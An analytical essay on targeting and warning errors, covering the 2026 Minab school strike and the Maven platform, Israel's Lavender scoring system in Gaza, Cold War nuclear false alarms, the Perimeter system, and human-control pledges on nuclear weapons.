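In this example, all six checks depend on one label. This is an extreme case of two sensors sharing a cause of error. Only fresh evidence about the building, such as a recent image or a local map, can reveal the mistake, and only if a reviewer compares it with the folder instead of using the folder to interpret it.

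### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead.

Outside researchers have gathered evidence about the strike without help from the Pentagon. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the research group recorded the names and ages of the dead, which the Associated Press used in its own reconstruction. *When intelligence fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, reports that the investigative group Bellingcat located footage of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school on the same day, and that munitions experts judged fragments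 to be consistent with a Tomahawk. No country in the war other than the United States is known to use that missile. Al Jazeera found from satellite images that the school had been clearly separate from the base for at least ten years.

Al Jazeera suggested that the pattern of the strike might point to a deliberate attack on the school. The images cannot show whether the planners knew it was a school, because they would also have aimed at the building if they had mistaken it for a military site.

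The explanation for the mistake comes almost entirely from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, contradicting President Trump's suggestion that Iran might be to blame. According to people briefed on the inquiry, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the base.

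Other accounts differ in the details. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building was an approved target listed as a factory. A second said an arms depot in the same area was on the list, but did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or planners had mistaken the school for the depot. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the building had been classified as a naval facility. An analyst had noticed the change to a school in 2019 and recorded it, but in a tool not linked to the official target database.

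The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises what three sources told CNN in July. They said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, that officials bypassed them for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

If both reports are right, missing information was only part of the problem, because someone had known about the school for seven years and the software had warned that the entry was old. Staff could apparently continue despite the alerts. A system that automatically removed such a target until someone rechecked it would have reversed the default, much as semi-automatic mode does for a missile launch. It would also have slowed the first day, since strikes on some real military sites would have had to wait for a reviewer.

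The Pentagon has published no findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in the summer that the Pentagon had begun an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members. O'Connor writes that the results were still unreleased on 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) states that Pentagon investigators found that old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, but readers cannot check this against a public document. The nearest thing to an official admission is testimony by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

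Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. The reported 2019 note and the alerts strengthen that argument, because they suggest that a check was possible and would have taken little effort.

### Maven and the dispute over AI's part

US forces planned the opening attacks with the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* explains that Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, identifies possible targets and presents them for approval. O'Connor reports that it helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) cites a Pentagon official as saying that more than 100,000 personnel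 were using it by September. Anthropic's language model Claude was built into the platform at the time of the strike.

The organisations involved have given these positions:

- **The Pentagon** says that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike.
- **Palantir** says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reports.
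- **Anthropic's** chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. Amodei did not know what part Claude had played, if any, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*.

Semafor's sources also blame people rather than AI. This is plausible, because analysts would not need software to find a site that had been on a list for years. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts can be true if the software mostly ranked or assembled entries that analysts had made long before. According to heise online, Maven took the wrong classification from the database and passed it on.

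Even if all three organisations are right, Maven could still have contributed by presenting the approving officers with a wrong label among hundreds of others. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from unchallenged assumptions. In his view, AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

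Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Planners also use more public information and follow stricter rules for refreshing a target before a strike. These changes add the independent evidence that the storehouse example lacked. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a mistake that an analyst catches in one operation could recur in the next unless someone also changes the original entry.

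### Lavender's score and its threshold

The most detailed account of software that ranks people as targets is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation into Israel's war in Gaza published with the Hebrew site Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with such systems. It describes Lavender as a program that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

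The developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which features these people shared, then searched for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 gives examples of features such a program might use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. Lavender gave each person a score, and anyone whose score passed a threshold became a potential target.

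By the officers' account, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people, and if the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of them were not affiliated with Hamas. They would be only about one in 600 of Gaza's residents but a tenth of the people marked, the same base-rate effect as with friendly aircraft over Iraq.

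The 10 per cent figure also has weaknesses. A sample of 300, for instance, would have a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points either way, so the number of wrong entries could be from about 2,400 to 5,000. The meaning of "affiliated" matters more. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom this source did not regard as militants. A checker who used the same loose definition would have counted some of these people as correctly identified.

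The error rate also applied to only one threshold, and the army changed the threshold. An officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The people added this way had lower scores, so a larger share of them were probably marked by mistake. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly. If a looser one adds 17,000 more, 30 per cent of them wrongly, errors rise from 2,000 to 7,100, or 19 per cent of the longer list. The army would have needed a new sample at each threshold to know the true rate.

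The officers said that before approving a strike on a junior target, they had to check only that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women members. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target. The check could catch a case where the program had wrongly marked a woman, but not one where it had wrongly marked a man. B. said a common mistake arose when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother.

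### The limit on civilian deaths

The approving officer also had to apply a casualty limit. Two of the officers told +972 Magazine that, in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender had marked. In earlier wars it had accepted no civilian deaths when attacking junior operatives. For a battalion or brigade commander, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions.

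A limit for each strike does not cap total bystander deaths, which also depend on the number of strikes, and it does not account for mistakes about the target. Suppose 100 strikes each kill five bystanders, well below the limit of 15. If 10 of the 100 targets are wrong, the strikes kill at most 90 militants and 510 other people, or 5.7 for each militant. If one target in five is also away from home, the ratio rises to about 7. The officers said that strikes sometimes hit a house when the intended person was out, because nobody had checked in real time.

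Staff also have to check the limit against an estimate, because they cannot count the people in a house before the bomb falls. According to the investigation, automated software miscalculated the number of civilians in each household. If the software predicts 12 deaths, an officer can approve the strike under a limit of 15 even if 30 people are at home.

### Israel's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to identify people as militants, that such programs only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target under military directives and international law. It denied having a kill list of the kind described. In a statement reported by Fortune (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

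Some of the dispute is about wording. A database that scores people can also be called an "auxiliary tool", and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target has formally examined it. The substantive disagreement is over how much checking took place. The only direct public evidence on that is the officers' testimony on one side and the military's description of its rules on the other. Other evidence for the scores and thresholds comes from a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a program that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, with a threshold set by staff, and said the army had used it in 2021.

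Later reporting has added details but has not confirmed the central figures. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israel routinely ran its targeting systems with confidence levels as low as 80 per cent. If that figure is a well-calibrated probability, one in five people at the threshold is the wrong person. By the formula for alarm thresholds, acting at 80 per cent treats a wrongful attack as four times as bad as missing a militant, compared with nine times at 90 per cent, though neither this ratio nor the one-in-five error rate accounts for bystanders.

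In August 2025 Common Dreams reported on classified Israeli data, obtained by journalists, suggesting that civilians made up at least 83 per cent of Palestinians killed up to May of that year. That figure covers every kind of attack, so it does not measure Lavender's accuracy. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that the army appeared to have accepted a higher rate of civilian casualties than before. The military replied that, if anything, its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made human decisions more accurate.

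B. offered a similar defence. B. said that everyone in the unit had lost someone in the attack of 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point, but testing it would require the error rate of officers working without Lavender, which nobody has published. It is also a better argument for using the score than for skipping the check, because a second officer could have reviewed the evidence behind the score.

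### How much time approval gets

The time available for each target follows from the number of reviewers and the number of targets:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × minutes available / targets

The table applies this to the pace of the war on Iran, with reviewers on duty around the clock. The numbers of reviewers are assumptions. The last column spreads 13,000 targets evenly over 30 days.

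| Reviewers on duty | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | About 433 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 166 minutes |

If two people must examine each target separately, the review times halve. The times underestimate how long reviewers would have for the first day of a planned war, because they can start earlier. With the 48 hours that Semafor mentions, ten reviewers would have 29 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets. Once the war is under way, new targets arrive while earlier ones are still waiting for review, and the daily rate becomes the constraint.

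In 14 minutes, a reviewer can probably read a folder and look at one recent image. Finding out when a building changed hands, or watching who enters and leaves over a day, takes much longer. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have "exceedingly small" windows to review targets and that mistakes will follow.

More staff could relieve much of this pressure. Spending an hour reviewing each of 1,000 targets a day would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts, far fewer than Maven's 100,000 users. Trained image analysts are scarcer than Maven users, and some checks depend on a satellite passing over at the right time. Even so, a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day could probably find 125 reviewers if its commanders required the review before each strike.

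Checking each of Lavender's 37,000 targets for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours of work, which ten officers could finish in two 12-hour shifts. At ten minutes per target, the checks take about 6,170 hours, or more than seven weeks for the same ten officers working the same shifts. One source said that errors were accepted because in war there was no time to build a case against every target.

Extra minutes help only if the reviewer has something new to look at. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 entries are out of date. A reviewer who only rereads the folder will find none of them, whether in 14 minutes or an hour, but might find eight by comparing it with a recent image. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. But if 990 of every 1,000 entries are sound, analysts will learn from experience that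 questioning them is usually a waste of time.

Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, makes a similar argument in Military Times about people whose only task is to approve. Dickerson's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It stopped with unexplained error messages so often that operators became used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died. The comparison fits the reported alerts in the Pentagon's targeting platform if staff saw so many warnings about old data that they stopped treating them as reasons to wait. A planner could test for this before a war by inserting a few entries known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject.

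### When commanders loosen the limits

The alleged fault at Minab was outdated information. Making settings easier to change during a war could help correct such errors, but it could also make it easier to loosen limits on strikes, as reports from Gaza suggest. Officers said the army there changed several settings within weeks, and each change allowed more strikes. They said it extended attacks on people in their homes from senior commanders to all ranks, raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and let staff lower the score threshold from day to day.

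Some loosening can be reasonable. The threshold formula implies a lower threshold when an enemy becomes more dangerous, and the law of war lets commanders weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. But B. said the threshold was lowered because there was a shortage of targets and superiors were shouting for more. A shortage of targets does not make a person with a low score more dangerous or more likely to be a militant.

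US forces may face the same temptation. In July, Cooper told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor. A command in that position can slow down, strike old sites again or accept weaker candidates. Accepting weaker candidates will be attractive if the command judges success by the number of targets struck, as Feldstein believes US leaders have done.

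Changes during a war can also make strikes safer, as Central Command's new checks after Minab were meant to do. Commanders could still allow such changes, while guarding against pressure to loosen the rules, by making the rules easier to tighten than to relax. Any reviewer could suspend a target or lower a casualty limit at once, but raising the limit or lowering a score threshold would require a senior commander's written reasons and a fresh sample of errors. This would slow the response when a real change in the threat called for looser rules, but the delay would matter far less than it would for an air defence crew, since most targets on a prepared list can wait a day.

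Setting limits in peacetime does not guarantee that they stay strict either. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025, months before the war on Iran, the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The administration also widened the categories of permitted targets and let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force, according to current and former national security staff. Some of those officials believe the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths.

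## Nuclear warning systems and responses planned in advance

Planners can usually postpone a decision about a doubtful entry on a target list, but a president who doubts a report of incoming nuclear missiles has only a few minutes, because the attack may destroy the forces that would retaliate. Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warheads land. US planners call their version "launch under attack". It is meant to make an attack on missile silos pointless, since the silos would be empty by the time the warheads arrived. Leaders must therefore act on sensor data before any explosion has confirmed the attack.

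### From sensor to president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated a series of false alarms, describes the American warning system at the time. A land-based missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could take much less. Infrared satellites detected the heat of the burning motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detected the missile some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so their errors are more independent.

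If detection takes one minute, assessment six, and sending orders and launching missiles from their silos another five, a 30-minute flight leaves 18 minutes to reach the president, explain the situation and get a decision. A submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight leaves no time, and it might be aimed at the command posts. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir in which Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes.

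According to Hart and Goldwater, four command posts received the warnings, and their officers assessed a warning in up to three telephone conferences, each more senior than the last. The posts were NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and its alternate in Maryland.

| Conference | Who takes part | What it settles | Held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
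|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Whether the data show a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The nature of the threat, and first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | The response | None |

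A possible threat therefore came up about every four days, and every one was harmless. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, so they also reacted to natural events with infrared signatures similar to a launch's. One of the four threat assessment conferences took place after a radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and the system reported it as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide who joined the call at four in the morning, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

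A president who received a warning would choose among attacks that planners had already worked out. US plans from the mid-1970s grouped these into major, selected and limited options, and a military aide carries a summary of the options wherever the president goes. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, expect leaders to keep relying on such plans even if software speeds up planning, because crews, weapons and refuelling aircraft must be able to reach their targets in wartime. A president could ask for something else, but staff could hardly assign new targets and timings to hundreds of weapons in five minutes.

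Waiting until the warheads land needs no plan and is by far the safest response to a false alarm. A country loses less by waiting if it has submarines at sea that would survive the attack. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought the United States had moved the wrong way in the late 1970s, when planners wrote launch under attack into the war plans. In his view, this weakened an older safeguard, confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

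### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. The usual story is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

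The network treated any attack data from NORAD's warning computer as evidence and sent it automatically to the other command posts. Nothing in the data immediately marked it as a test. The mistake was exposed by a second path, which bypassed that computer and carried some sensor data directly to the command posts. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, while NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The staff were following a procedure, using a path that designers had provided for such a case.

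Other preset responses had already begun. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. The memo is the better evidence because it was secret and Brown wrote it within two weeks of the event, although he was also defending his own department.

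Gates gives a more alarming account, which he recalls hearing from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. This account is hard to reconcile with the memo, which describes officers having doubts almost at once. If it is accurate, Brzezinski heard the missile count several minutes before he heard of the command posts' doubts.

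### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending test messages. These were designed with the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, so one wrong digit was enough to report an attack. Early on 3 June 1980, a 46-cent circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, then 200, and some minutes later 2,020 missiles on another warning line.

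SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack, and within two minutes crews were on their way to start their engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, notes that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The low threshold is justified because a bomber on the ground has only minutes to escape and starting its engines is reversible.

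Officers soon concluded that the warning was false because the sensors showed no missiles, the command posts' displays contradicted one another, and the numbers changed in ways that no real attack would produce. Comparing the displays with the sensors was part of their procedures. Recognising that the numbers made no sense took some judgement, but nobody had to depart from orders.

The response continued after they reached this conclusion. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling that conference set off protective measures, regardless of why it was called. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off and left the ground after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no attack. Much the same thing happened with the Patriot launchers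 in 2003, when an officer used a familiar order for a new purpose and the response attached to it went ahead.

Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, a newly added software check failed to stop them, and bomber crews started their engines again. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the repairs. NORAD gave its test messages a separate format and installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to others. It also moved software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, to prevent a repeat of the November 1979 incident. SAC changed its standing instruction so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

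Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had never been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the outcome could have been worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one appeared to reach the United States. If the chip had failed that morning, the sensors would have shown real launches, and comparing the warning with the sensor data, which exposed the false alarm in June, would have partly confirmed it.

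The senators also worried about whether the staff could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were sorting out false data. They wrote that officers under that kind of pressure need checklists thought through beforehand, but it was unclear whether anyone could write one for every scenario. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

### The satellite alarm of September 1983

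The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is less well documented. Accounts of it rely mainly on interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite warning centre south of Moscow, and on the memoirs of Yury Votintsev, the general in charge of missile defence. The alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

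Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, looking for the bright plume of a rocket against the darkness of space. That night the software mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for a plume. The computer reported one launch and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he later said he had not been sure. An attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, he distrusted the new system, and the operators watching the satellite's image could see no plume. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches either, but they could not have detected the missiles until minutes later.

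By his own account, Petrov was supposed to pass on what the system reported, so he departed from procedure. How much depended on him is uncertain, because he controlled no weapons and the officers above him might well have waited for the radars before advising anyone to fire. His reasoning also relied on an expectation, formed well before that night, that a real American attack would be enormous. By that standard, he would have dismissed a real but small strike aimed at the Soviet leadership and believed a false alarm like the one in 1979, when NORAD's screens showed 2,200 missiles.

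### RYaN and the scoring of routine activity

The KGB also tried to detect an attack long before any missile was launched. In a 1981 speech, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov set the agency the "main objective" of not missing the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). The resulting programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

Under RYaN, intelligence officers received lists of signs to watch for. Many of the known examples come from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Moscow asked officers to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours. It also asked how much blood donors were paid, apparently unaware that British donors were unpaid. A later list in the East German archives has 292 indicators. The KGB also had a computer model that scored Soviet strength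 against American strength, which was fixed at 100. According to a 1990 report by a US presidential advisory board, the Soviet score had fallen to about 45 by 1984, and a score below 40 would have meant dangerous inferiority.

A warning sign, like a radar track, is evidence of an attack only to the extent that it is more common before an attack than in peacetime. Suppose there are 20 signs, each with a 90% chance of appearing before an attack and a 50% chance in peacetime. On an ordinary day, about ten will be present. An analyst who treats the signs as independent and counts only those ten will conclude that the odds of an attack have risen about 350-fold. The ten missing signs should count too, and they far outweigh the others because nearly all 20 should appear before a real attack. Counting both shows that an attack has become much less likely. A programme that asks its officers to report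 only the signs they find will tend to produce the analyst's error.

RYaN's signs were not independent either, since a single exercise or political crisis can keep the lights on in several ministries at once. Gordievsky said that officers in London reported signs they did not believe in, because Moscow had asked for them, and that their reports then added to Moscow's alarm. A list fixed in advance still has some merit, because officers who know what to look for can notice a pattern that no single report would reveal. The Soviet Union also had reason to watch for warnings, having suffered a catastrophic surprise attack in 1941 after its leaders dismissed many of them. But RYaN's designers would have needed to record how often each sign appeared in ordinary weeks before giving it any weight.

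Historians disagree about how dangerous this became in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. A US intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had seen no real danger of imminent war. But the advisory board's 1990 report concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without meaning to, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The National Security Archive holds that senior Soviet figures feared, "to varying degrees", a first strike under cover of the exercise. The historian Simon Miles disputes the war scare, arguing that RYaN was still under construction in 1983 and that Soviet commanders could tell an exercise from an attack.

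These views can be reconciled, because an official could fear a surprise attack in general without believing that one was due that week. Soviet forces certainly took precautions. Photographs on 9 November showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany, a week after Soviet aircraft there had stopped flying. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, on why the halt had not alarmed American analysts: "the absence of flying could always be explained". The analysts risked making the opposite mistake to RYaN's by finding an innocent reason for each sign in turn. This evidence does not establish that RYaN's reports caused the Soviet alert.

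### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared a strike that would kill them before they could order a reply. In the 1980s, their engineers developed a system called Perimeter to make sure the reply would come anyway. Russian officials have said little about it, so most public information comes from interviews with people who worked on it, many of which appear in David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*.

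In those accounts, Perimeter stayed dormant until leaders switched it on in a crisis. It then checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for loss of contact with the political and military leaders. If both conditions held, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The National Security Archive therefore describes the system as semi-automatic.

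It is unclear how much the officers could decide. They would be cut off from everyone who might tell them what had happened, so they would have little basis for questioning the system's conclusion. A single nuclear explosion might also satisfy both conditions while the leadership was still alive, because it can destroy communications over a wide area. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter put launch orders in so few hands "with so much automation".

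Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, defended it by arguing that it gave leaders a reason to wait. Without it, a leader who receives an uncertain warning must decide within minutes or risk losing the ability to retaliate. With it, the leader can switch the system on and see whether any warheads arrive. If the warning is false, none will, and Perimeter's first condition will not be met. The system could have served this purpose in secret because its role was to reassure Soviet leaders, whereas an automatic threat meant to deter an enemy has to be known to that enemy. The argument assumes that leaders would trust Perimeter enough to hold their fire and that someone would remember to switch it off. No public record shows a Soviet leader facing that choice.

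The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, mentions unconfirmed media claims that Perimeter now uses AI. Johnson warns that further automation could fail by blocking a launch that leaders had ordered or by causing one that they had not.

### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Russia joined neither statement. The 2024 statement is narrower because it covers only the decision itself, while the 2022 promise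 also covers at least some of the warning chain, such as the satellite reports and NORAD assessments that inform the decision.

People controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons throughout the alarms of 1979 and 1980. If Brzezinski had telephoned Carter with a false count of 2,200 missiles and Carter had ordered an attack, the 2024 standard of human control would still have been met. The 2022 wording comes closer to addressing the problem, but "critical" and "involvement" are open to interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether an officer who reads a model's summary is sufficiently involved in informing the president.

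Durkalec and colleagues think that new technology could either improve or degrade a leader's ability to tell real alarms from false ones. The false alarm of June 1980 illustrates both possibilities. A program that compared NORAD's messages with the sensors could have rejected the warning before any crew reached its bomber. But officers recognised the fault partly because they saw that their displays disagreed, and a program that merged every source into a single probability of attack would hide that disagreement unless it was designed to show it. AI could also help planners prepare the options from which a president later chooses, though a person would still authorise the launch in all these cases.

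Trump and Xi returned to the subject in September 2026. The Chinese account of their meeting includes the statement that "AI must be kept under human control", which is broader and vaguer than the 2024 sentence. The US account announces a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan notes that these measures are voluntary and have no means of enforcement or verification, and compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. A clause in the 2027 US defence bill deals with nuclear weapons and human control in domestic law.

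Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments readily disavow algorithms that launch weapons by themselves but have yet to renounce them formally. It is still fairly hopeful about agreements, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly enough that rules written now would not be obsolete within months. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for such agreements to turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest what those safeguards might look like. The warning system already had a direct line from sensors to command posts, which helped to expose the false warnings in both years. The repairs of 1980 changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled a warning, and added a rule that SAC's duty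 officer should normally compare two sources before alerting the bombers.

The incident channel could help with a different danger. US and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system which interfered with a nuclear command network might leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Washington and Moscow prepared for urgent messages of this kind in a 1976 protocol that apparently stayed secret until 2013. A message whose meaning both sides have agreed on beforehand is also a setting fixed in peacetime, and it saves drafting time in a crisis. The summit accounts that Lonergan quotes include no deadline for the other side's reply.

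## How preset responses on two sides can drive escalation

In June 1980, a faulty circuit caused a false alarm, and American bomber crews started their engines. If Soviet forces had noticed and begun preparations of their own, the alarm could have lasted longer, because each side's precautions would have looked to the other like signs of an attack. Standing orders can produce this kind of escalation even if everyone on both sides follows them correctly.

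### The timetables of 1914

The best-known case is the outbreak of the First World War. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in June 1914, Austria-Hungary prepared to punish Serbia, with German support. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. The continental powers all depended on mobilisation, the calling up of reservists and their transport to the frontier by train. The political scientist Van Evera (1984) notes that this could multiply an army's strength within two weeks, so leaders thought a delay of even a few days could be disastrous.

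Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its Schlieffen Plan relied on Russia being slow to mobilise. Most of the German army would defeat France first and then turn east. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not respond therefore left Germany less time to defeat France. German troops also had to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège before the Belgians could organise its defence, so German mobilisation led almost directly to an invasion.

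Russia's leaders at first wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary. Their generals told them that no plan for this existed, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways so badly that Russia could not mobilise against Germany afterwards. The leaders then had to choose between mobilising against both countries and backing down.

| Step | Reaction |
|---|---|
| 25–26 July: Russia sends secret orders for preliminary measures | German intelligence concludes on the afternoon of 27 July that they have begun |
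| 28 July: Russia announces a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary for the next day | Germany warns on 29 July that it will mobilise in reply |
| 30 July, 6 p.m.: Russia orders general mobilisation | Berlin receives reliable confirmation at 11:45 a.m. on 31 July and orders preliminary mobilisation at 1 p.m. |

Van Evera estimates that rivals detected most secret steps within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in one or two days. A state could therefore gain at most two to four days by moving first. Leaders thought this worth having, and some believed they could hide what they were doing. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, apparently did not realise that the army would announce general mobilisation on public posters. The German ambassador caused "real stupefaction" when he arrived at the ministry that morning with one of the posters.

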